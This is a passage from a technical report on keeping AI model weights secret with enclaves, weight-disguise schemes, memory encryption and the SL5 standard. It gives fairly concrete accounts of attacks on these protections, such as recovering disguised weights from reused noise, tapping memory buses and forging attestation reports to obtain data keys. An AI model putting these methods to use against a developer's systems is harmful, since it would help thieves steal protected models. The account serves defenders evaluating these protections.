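Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on 12 models, up to the largest version of GPT-2, using a laptop with an Intel SGX enclave and an NVIDIA GPU. Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model on the GPU, but was 8 to 9 times faster than running everything in the enclave. The models' classifications didn't change. The disguised models take more storage because Amulet adds matrices for the operations between layers. One image model grew from 43 to 56 MB, and a larger one from 223 to 677 MB.

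Amulet's enclave prepares new noise and masks for every run, which took 0.72 seconds for the smallest GPT-2. It can do this while the device is idle, but a chatbot runs its model once for each token, so a 200-token answer would need about two and a half minutes of preparation. Amulet therefore suits occasional classification better than long conversations. Intel has dropped SGX from its consumer processors, so a new product would need a different enclave, though Mao and colleagues expect the method to work on other enclaves.

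They argue that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. This is slightly too strong, because multiplying by invertible matrices preserves a matrix's rank (the number of independent rows), although the rank alone would rarely help a thief. A more serious concern is that their proof treats each layer separately. In a language model, the design has to use the same mask at the input and output of an attention block, which creates relationships between the disguised matrices. The proof would be more convincing if it covered all the matrices together, as the device's owner sees them.

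*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) protects image models with a method called ConvShatter. It splits each filter (a small block of weights) into a remainder and a mixture of shared random pieces, then adds decoy filters and shuffles the order. The GPU processes all the pieces, and the enclave uses its record of these changes to recombine the results. The models' accuracy didn't change. On AlexNet, a small model and the only one in the published speed table, throughput was 71% of the baseline, compared with 56% for an earlier scheme called GroupCover. The abstract also gives a 16% reduction in overhead, next to a leftover note to replace the figure with the real value.

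Zheng and colleagues measured security by dividing the accuracy of a thief's copy by that of a copy trained only on the model's answers. The ratio was 2.6 for unprotected models, 1.14 for GroupCover and 0.56 for ConvShatter. A ratio below 1 means that, in this particular attack, using the disguised weights made the copy worse than training on the answers alone. It doesn't show that ConvShatter is safer than revealing no weights, because a thief can ignore the disguised weights and train only on the answers, which gives a ratio of 1.

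ConvShatter's handling of noise is also unclear. The preparation stage calculates and stores the effect of one random mask, but the instructions for running the model specify new noise each time. The stored effect can cancel only the noise it was calculated from, so an implementer would have to reuse the mask or repeat the computationally intensive calculation.

### The attack on precomputed noise

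Saini and colleagues examined what happens when designers save time by having the enclave prepare its noise in advance. They started from *TransLinkGuard* (2024), which shuffles each layer's weights and has the enclave add noise to the data before reordering it to match. In their test on LLaMA-3 8B, the first token took 187 seconds when the enclave generated new noise for every token and 3.6 seconds when it prepared the noise in advance.

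The faster version stores a small set of noise vectors, such as ten, along with their effects on the weights. For each new input, the enclave mixes the vectors in random proportions and mixes their effects in the same proportions. This avoids the large multiplication and reduces the enclave's memory use from about 224 MB per layer to 0.7 MB.

The shortcut uses random mixtures of stored noise, which hide data less well than new noise because the mixtures can vary in only ten directions, while the data varies in thousands. After watching slightly more than ten outputs, an attacker can work out those directions and filter them out. The attacker can then recover the secret order of the weights and, from that, the weights. The attack needs no flaw in the enclave's hardware and no public version of the model.

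| Model | Time to recover one layer's secret order |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 6 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 25 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 101 minutes |

These times are for an unoptimised, single-threaded program. At six minutes a layer, the 32 layers of LLaMA-3 8B would take a little over three hours. The rebuilt model scored the same as the original on a mathematics test and ran at 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

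Saini and colleagues attacked their own simulation of a system like TransLinkGuard that uses stored noise, so their results apply only to versions of the scheme that do the same. They argue that designers need stored noise to make such schemes fast enough for language models. The same flaw affects Soter and TSQP, in which the enclave checks the GPU's work by hiding test inputs among the real ones. Because the tests are mixtures of a few stored examples, an attacker can recognise them, process them correctly and tamper with everything else.

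Mixing a random subset of the stored vectors makes the attacker collect more samples, but the attack still succeeds every time. Storing more vectors doesn't fix the problem either, because the attacker's work grows only in proportion to their number, and an enclave with 128 MB has room for at most about 56 per layer.

A sounder fix is to prepare noise while the device is idle, as Amulet does, and use each piece only once. For LLaMA-3 8B, the noise and its effects would need about 2.4 MB per token and take over two seconds to prepare. A 500-token answer would therefore need 1.2 GB of stored noise and about 19 minutes of preparation. The enclave would have to keep most of this data encrypted in ordinary memory. The data would also need protection against rollback, because an owner who restored an old copy could make the enclave use the same noise twice.

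### The disguise joins the trusted computing base

When a design sends disguised weights to an untrusted GPU, the GPU's hardware, firmware and driver are no longer part of the trusted computing base for keeping the weights secret, but the disguise scheme is. If the scheme's mathematics is wrong, its random numbers are predictable or it reuses noise, the device's owner can recover the weights even if the enclave works correctly.

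Disguise schemes have had much less scrutiny than the ciphers that protect stored files. Many of them only reorder or rescale the columns of a weight matrix, because an enclave can undo those changes with little computation. Neither change alters a column's direction, so if the developer made the model by fine-tuning a public one, a thief can match the disguised columns to the public ones and work out the secret order.

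ArrowCloak, published in 2025, tried to fix this weakness by adding a different multiple of one secret vector to each column, which changes the columns' directions. About a year later, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that broke it. Because every column contains the same secret vector, an attacker can estimate the vector from all the columns together and remove it. Across six tests, the attack recovered at least 99.92% of the secret order, and the rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94–99.5% of inputs.

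ArrowCloak's designers argued that breaking it would require solving a well-known hard problem in cryptography. Liu and colleagues point out that the designers only rewrote their scheme to resemble that problem. To support their claim, they needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve the hard problem.

The natural fix is to use many secret vectors instead of one. With 512 vectors, the rebuilt model's agreement with the original fell from 95.5% to 48%, but the attack still recovered 99.98% of the secret order. More vectors also give the enclave more work, which these schemes are meant to avoid.

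Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found that several leading schemes, including ArrowCloak and TSQP, combine the same four basic operations, and that one attack on the combined form worked against all of them. They propose two further operations that mix columns and disturb rows. In their tests, these reduced the thief's copy, on average, to the accuracy of one trained only on the model's answers. They tested the repair only against their existing attack, without adapting it, and don't claim that the repair is secure in general.

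As with a leaked key, an update can't protect copies already taken. Liu and colleagues' attack needs only the disguised weights and the public model, so a device owner who saved the disguised weights from GPU memory last year can recover the protected model today.

Developers should keep the whole model inside the enclave when it is small enough, and disguise weights outside it only if they could accept those weights being stolen within a few years. They should be especially careful with fine-tuned versions of public models, because the attacks on column-based disguises start from the public original.

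## Attacks on the trusted parts: memory hardware, side channels and cryptography

A design that excludes the host, the storage and the network depends more heavily on the components it still trusts. An attacker who gains nothing from taking over the operating system can target the processor, the code inside the enclave or the ciphers instead. If one of these fails, the operating system may be able to read the weights.

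### How server processors encrypt memory

A server's processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to the memory modules. Current server processors encrypt deterministically, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for defending enclaves against physical attacks. As long as the key stays the same, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Someone watching the connection between the processor and memory can therefore tell when a value repeats at an address.

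Intel's older SGX enclaves for personal computers didn't have this weakness, because their encryption changed with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that this protection was dropped from server processors, along with the defence against replayed data, to increase protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. A 140 GB model needs the larger amount, so enclaves that can hold it are easier to attack.

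### Four attacks on memory

In 2024 and 2025, university teams defeated enclaves four times by attacking the memory modules or the connection to them. The table gives the teams' own cost figures. SecurityWeek reported the figure for BadRAM, KU Leuven published a similar figure for Battering RAM (under 50 euros), and the WireTap figure appears in a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

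| Attack | Protection defeated | Equipment | Access needed | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | $10 | A memory module, or on some servers only the operating system's kernel | Protected memory; false attestation reports |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | $50 | The motherboard | Reading and changing SGX memory; an Intel attestation key; false AMD reports |
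| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The motherboard | An Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | The motherboard and the kernel | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |

All four attacks broke the processor's protection of memory, and each gave whoever controlled the server access to secrets that the hardware should have hidden.

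In BadRAM, a memory module reports a false size when the server starts. According to the University of Birmingham's *Flaw in computer memory leads to global security fixes*, the processor then uses addresses for memory that doesn't exist, so two addresses lead to the same physical location. An attacker with access to one address can reach the data the processor protects at the other. *Rogue Memory*, a copy of the researchers' website, says that Intel's TDX and the server version of its SGX resisted the attack because trusted firmware already checked for duplicate addresses at start-up.

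AMD responded with firmware that makes a similar check. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* also recommends memory modules that lock the size information, and says that the attestation report shows whether a machine has the fix. A developer can therefore write a release policy that refuses unpatched machines. This policy is useful even where nobody can physically reach the servers, because the excluded operating system could mount the attack by itself on a server with a non-compliant module. AMD's description of the flaw, quoted in Eclypsium's *BadRAM-ifications*, includes attackers who have only kernel-level access to such a server.

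Battering RAM also creates duplicate addresses, but only after the start-up check has finished, so the fixes for BadRAM don't detect it. According to the team's conference abstract, reposted by the blog cysecstream (2026), the attack can read and write any data in Intel's protected memory region and bypass attestation on fully updated AMD systems. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains that AMD's secure processor attested a virtual machine with a back door as the genuine one.

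Keysight added that these attacks did not directly apply to DDR5 memory or to Intel TDX. Six days later Chuang and colleagues announced TEE.fail, which works on both. TDX's optional integrity protection can detect altered data, but it doesn't detect TEE.fail, which only reads data passing between the processor and memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors as the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and the newer Xeon 6. The attacker also has to control the operating system's kernel. According to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes about three minutes.

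AMD's newest server processors hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor as a defence against earlier attacks that ran entirely in software. This does not stop an attacker who taps the connection between the processor and memory. Chuang and colleagues used such a tap to recover signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran in a confidential virtual machine on one of these processors. OpenSSL's developers had written the signing code specifically to resist side channels.

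### Physical attacks are out of scope

Neither AMD nor Intel has offered a fix for TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a report from members of the Battering RAM team. Intel says that TEE.fail doesn't change its position on physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware is in use.

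The vendors' position is reasonable for the data centres they built these enclaves for, where the operator guards the building and an attacker who can open a server has already passed several other barriers. Both vendors also published the limit in advance. Their critics reply that many customers buy enclaves so that they don't have to trust the operator, and that these customers assume "memory encryption" covers the wires. A talk abstract from TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026) lists tapping the memory connection among the threats that confidential computing promises to stop.

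Before TEE.fail, defenders of enclaves could also argue that such attacks needed a laboratory, and an earlier estimate put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, using hobbyist tools. That cost won't deter anyone who wants a valuable model, so protecting the weights depends on keeping attackers from physically reaching the server.

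Physical access is hard to get in a large cloud, where a thief has to reach the right machine among thousands. It is easy on a customer's own premises, where the operator can take the server out of service for a week and open it without anyone's permission. ANSSI's warning about hostile administrators applies here. A developer who ships weights to a customer's building should assume that a determined customer can extract them, and should rely on the contract and on choosing customers who have something to lose by breaking it.

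### Why a stolen attestation key is the worst case

An attacker who reads an enclave's memory gets the model running in it, but one who extracts an attestation key can obtain models that never ran on the machine the key came from.

An attacker who has stolen the hardware's signing key can forge an attestation document without an enclave. The document contains the approved measurement, which is often not secret, along with the attacker's own public key and whatever nonce the key service requested. It passes every check in the reference design, so the key service encrypts the data key with the attacker's public key. The attacker can then decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer, and the log records a normal release to an approved program.

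Most of the safeguards in the earlier designs concern the software that runs in the enclave, which the thief doesn't run. So it doesn't help to list exact measurements, make builds reproducible, review code, refuse debug mode or require two people to approve a policy change. Nothing on the thief's computer is protected, so its operating system regains all the access that the design removed.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on working systems. They took a key from an Intel machine whose status was "UpToDate", Intel's label for a machine with every current fix, and used it to sign reports for unprotected programs. They then attacked applications built with dstack, the system that publishes approved programs on a blockchain. One was a front end for a language model, which they ran outside any enclave. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation by presenting a genuine report from a GPU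 in a different computer. Software inside the confidential virtual machine normally ties the GPU's report to the processor's, but an attacker who can forge the processor's report also controls that software.

If the key service accepts any genuine Intel chip, a thief can use a server they bought and doesn't need to get into the victim's data centre. The thief still needs the encrypted weights and a way to request the key, such as a customer's login, so the most likely thief is a customer or someone who has stolen a customer's credentials.

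A manufacturer can revoke a compromised chip's certificate only after learning of the compromise, and a thief who uses the key once and quietly gives no sign of it. As a stronger defence, some enclave users accept only particular machines. Chuang and colleagues describe two versions, one that verifies that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility and one that lists the individual processors that may receive secrets. *TEE Anchor* proposes that both the chip maker and an organisation endorse the machine. The WireTap team had also advised against accepting machines from just anyone.

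With such a list of approved machines, a key from the thief's own server is useless, so the thief has to reach one of the machines on the list. But whoever houses those machines and vouches for them becomes part of the trusted computing base. The C8s design already depends on the company that houses its machines not tampering with them. A list doesn't help when the customer houses the machines, because the server under attack is then the customer's own approved one.

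Protecting the attestation key would not be enough on its own. In one test, without attacking that key, Chuang and colleagues took an application's private key directly from its enclave and used it to get the master key for a whole network of machines. An enclave uses the same general type of private key to receive a model's data key, although Chuang and colleagues didn't try the attack on a model server.

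### Attacks that need only software

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that needs no physical access, so guards and locked racks don't prevent it. The attack runs unauthorised code on the security processor, the small separate processor that manages SEV-SNP inside the chip, and extracts the secret seed from which the chip's attestation keys are derived. It defeats the security processor's firmware protection and the circuit that controls access to the seed.

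AMD chips derive a different signing key for each firmware version, so that a verifier can tell whether a machine has the latest fixes. Someone who has the seed can derive the key for any version, including the newest, so a release policy that requires recent firmware, as C8s does, would accept a forged report. Updates cannot change the seed, because it is stored in the chip's fuses. A developer with valuable weights should exclude this processor generation from the release policy.

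*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues) is a different software attack on SEV-SNP. It exploits a feature of AMD's Zen processors to shift the stack pointer of a confidential virtual machine, the register that tells a running program where its working data is. This breaks the protected program's integrity, so it no longer does what its approved code specifies. The measurement still matches because it describes the software at launch.

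These two attacks weaken the case for enclaves more than the physical ones do. A cloud customer who trusts the provider to guard its buildings can disregard BadRAM's tampered memory modules, but not attacks by hostile software on the host, which confidential virtual machines are designed to withstand.

### Weights recovered through activation functions

A side channel leaks secrets through behaviour that the hardware doesn't hide, such as timing or the pattern of memory accesses. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, used one to recover a neural network's weights from an SGX enclave. Their attacker needs to control the operating system, know the enclave's code (as is normal with SGX) and feed inputs to the network, but doesn't need physical access to the hardware.

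Each artificial neuron applies an activation function to the weighted sum of its inputs. Many activation functions use the exponential function, and in common software for computing it, the number of steps depends on the input, with extremely large or small inputs finishing early. SGX hides the contents of memory, but the operating system can still pause the enclave after each instruction and see which 4 KB block of memory the instruction used. The operating system can therefore count the steps and estimate the size of the weighted sum, which depends on the model's weights.

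The main target was a network that predicts insurance costs from 11 inputs, running in a reduced version of Google's TensorFlow software. Spielman and colleagues recovered all 1,200 parameters of its first layer, which has 100 neurons. With about 20 runs per parameter, or 24,000 in total, the average error fell below 1%, although a few values were much further off. With 55 runs per parameter, accuracy reached the limit of the number format. Earlier attacks that copy a model by studying its answers need about 100 runs per parameter, while this attack doesn't need to see the answers.

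The deeper layers were much harder to attack. An attacker can choose the first layer's inputs, but the second layer's inputs depend on the first layer's outputs, which some activation functions limit to numbers between 0 and 1. In a smaller network, the team gathered much information about the second layer, but it lacked the plus and minus signs and couldn't be turned into weights.

The method would not scale to a large language model in this form. At 20 runs per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters would need 1.4 trillion runs, or 44 years at 1,000 runs a second. A language model also accepts only tokens from a fixed list, so an attacker couldn't feed it the extreme numbers the method relies on, and it usually runs on a GPU. The study is strong evidence about small models that run on the main processor. Spielman and colleagues expect the approach to carry over to confidential virtual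 machines, because other researchers have already stepped through AMD's and Intel's versions one instruction at a time. Attackers with physical access have recovered full models from power use and electromagnetic emissions.

The hardware worked as Intel documents it, and Intel makes developers responsible for avoiding memory accesses that depend on secrets. The mathematics library inside the enclave was the trusted part that failed. Cryptographers solved this problem in their own libraries by writing code that runs the same steps for every input, and Spielman and colleagues recommend the same for machine learning.

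They also surveyed common libraries and found no leak in the four functions they checked in the full version of TensorFlow, but PyTorch's sigmoid function did leak. PyTorch's softmax function was safe only on processors that report support for certain fast instructions. A program in an SGX enclave usually has to ask the host which instructions the processor supports, so a hostile host could give a false answer and make the program switch to the leaky version. One function in the reduced TensorFlow was safe with the compiler's usual settings but leaked when the team turned optimisation off, so the same source code can protect or expose the weights depending on how it is compiled.

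On recent Intel processors, an enclave can opt into AEX-Notify, which prevents the host from pausing the enclave at every instruction. It doesn't hide which blocks of memory the enclave uses, so it makes the attack harder but doesn't rule out others. Limiting the number and size of inputs would also slow an attacker down. Safe library code is the best of these defences because the library is part of the measured software, so the developer can set the release policy to admit only builds whose activation functions don't leak.

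### Encrypted weights that a thief keeps

The designs leave storage and the network outside the trusted computing base because everything that passes through them is encrypted. The encryption has to remain secure for as long as the weights are worth stealing, because a thief can copy an encrypted model today, keep it on a few dollars' worth of disk space, and wait for somebody to break the encryption. The thief could then decrypt the model without a server, login or attestation key, and the developer would have no way to notice.

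A hostile host can record the encrypted weights it fetches and every message it relays between the enclave and the key service. The table shows what an attacker could do if the mathematics behind each part of the reference design failed.

| Use of cryptography | What a break would allow | Would it work on older recordings? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the weights | Reading the model from the stored file | Yes |
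| Wrapping the data key | Recovering the data key from the wrapped copy stored with the file | Yes |
| Sending the data key to the enclave | Recovering the data key from recorded traffic | Yes, for a thief who also kept the file |
| Signing weights, certificates and attestation reports | Forging any of them | No, only from then on |
| Hashing software into measurements | Making a malicious program whose measurement matches an approved one | No, only from then on |

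A thief with the right recordings needs only one of the first three to fail. Developers also have less time to deal with these than with signatures. They can replace a signature method on the day somebody breaks it without losing anything signed earlier, but changing the encryption does not protect files and messages that a thief has already copied.

A developer can prepare for a break in the encryption without knowing which method will fail. The easiest step is to protect the data key with two unrelated methods, so that a thief has to break both. One can be an established method and the other a post-quantum method, designed to withstand quantum computers. This takes little extra work because the key is short and the 140 GB of weights don't need to be re-encrypted. The risk that a stolen copy could be decrypted later is another reason to restrict downloads of the encrypted file.

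Some parts are outside the developer's control. The chip maker chooses the method for signing attestation reports and builds much of it into the hardware, so changing the method may require replacing the processors.

### Physical protection and the SL5 standard

The most demanding published requirements for protecting weights assume that some trusted parts will fail. In 2024 RAND catalogued 38 ways to attack an AI developer's weights and defined five security levels. The top two cover operations by states and similarly capable institutions, and the fifth is for the operations they care about most. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that includes security staff from AI companies, says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice doesn't reach the fifth level.

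The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), released as a first draft in March 2026, sets requirements for defending against an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It covers a developer's internal network, where models train and do research, and requires that network to be cut off from the outside entirely. The draft would not suit a developer that has to send weights to customers, but it is one proposal for the protections enclaves need around them.

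Thiergart and colleagues put the machines in buildings that follow US government rules for handling secret intelligence, with double-door entrances, shielded racks and no unescorted visitors. AI accelerators need tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including the computing cores and the memory, and may have to erase their secrets when they detect an intrusion. A spy would have to get past guards, colleagues and alarms to reach a motherboard with TEE.fail's equipment. These measures make a physical attack much harder but don't remove the weakness in the memory encryption. They also add the guards, the staff and the people who vet them to the trusted computing base.

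The draft also requires more than encryption for the network. Traffic between sites must pass through two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose it. Cables carrying encrypted traffic from the machines that hold the weights also need physical protection, which goes further than the government rules the draft builds on. Thiergart and colleagues still list as an open question whether long-distance connections can be safe against such an attacker. Protecting the cables partly reverses the principle that a network needs no trust, and it would limit what a thief could record for later decryption.

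They also require hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. For the theft of a 140 GB model to take a year, the limit would have to be about 36 kilobits a second. At roughly four bytes per token of text, that allows about 1,100 tokens a second. This might be enough for a research group that sends out only finished results, but a public chatbot would need far more. The limit can't stop a 32-byte data key from getting out, so encrypted copies of the model have to stay behind it as well.

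### Taking the processor out of the base

Thiergart and colleagues find current accelerators inadequate for this level. Because NVIDIA's GPUs depend on an enclave on the main processor, a failure of Intel's or AMD's protection exposes the GPU too. Like Pattern Labs and Anthropic, they prefer an accelerator that attests itself and decrypts the weights internally, and they also want it to control access to its own memory. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that excludes the main processor from the trusted computing base and uses firmware on the accelerator to attest the sequence of tasks.

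With such a design, the memory attacks would no longer expose the weights, because the host's memory modules would hold them only in encrypted form. A key service that sends keys straight to the accelerator would not release them on the basis of a forged Intel or AMD report. An accelerator's own memory is also much harder to tap, because it is inside the chip package rather than in a slot. But the accelerator maker's attestation keys would become the single point of failure, and someone who extracted one could pose as an accelerator, as Chuang and colleagues posed as an Intel server.

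The draft also notes that a thief might combine several approved operations to copy the weights out. It suggests restricting the accelerator to a few fixed programs that reviewers have checked in combination. That would not require a new chip, whereas new hardware security features take vendors years to develop.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank the needs of AI security. Confidential computing for weights and other components came fourth in importance, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights came eighth. Several of the writers work for Irregular, which designs and tests this kind of protection, and they disclose that the company could profit from some of the recommendations. The ranking reflects what experts want built and doesn't show that either protection would stop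 an attack by a state.

### Scattering the weights in GPU memory

A stolen copy of the unencrypted weights in GPU memory is easy to interpret because serving software stores each layer in large continuous blocks and reads them in a regular order. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) removes that regularity with software alone. It shuffles weights within and between layers, scatters them across the GPU's physical memory, and alters the pattern of traffic between the processor and the GPU. The model server keeps a map of where the weights are, so the model runs at close to normal speed.

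The system is meant to protect against three kinds of attacker: another customer whose machine can reach the GPU, another GPU on the same fast connection, and someone with a probe on the hardware. Each could obtain raw data but not the map. Jain and colleagues state that their goal is to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy. They also say that anyone who compromises the host's operating system, hypervisor or firmware, or can read the map, defeats the scheme.

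CloakLM therefore trusts the component that enclaves exclude. It does not protect a model on a customer's own server, where the customer can read the map. Its long-term resistance to someone with only a raw copy is also uncertain, because the scattered pieces still contain the real weights. A developer who has fine-tuned a public model should expect the kind of attack that broke several reordering schemes for phones.

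The table compares the defences by the attack they face. The row for individual chips assumes that a trustworthy company houses them.

| Defence | Forged report from another machine | Tap on the server's own memory | Raw copy of GPU memory | Decryption of files copied earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting only listed chips | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| SL5 buildings and isolated network | Stops it, since outside machines can't connect | Much harder | Much harder | Fewer files to copy |
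| Accelerator that excludes the processor | Stops forged processor reports, not forged accelerator reports | Stops it, since the weights there are encrypted | Blocks software, not a probe inside the chip package | No effect |
| CloakLM | No effect | No effect | Harder to rebuild the model | No effect |

A cloud developer can adopt the first defence today by adding a list of processors to the release policy. The developer would have to update the list whenever the provider replaces a server, and a malicious addition to the list would be as dangerous as the policy edits that threaten a cloud key service.
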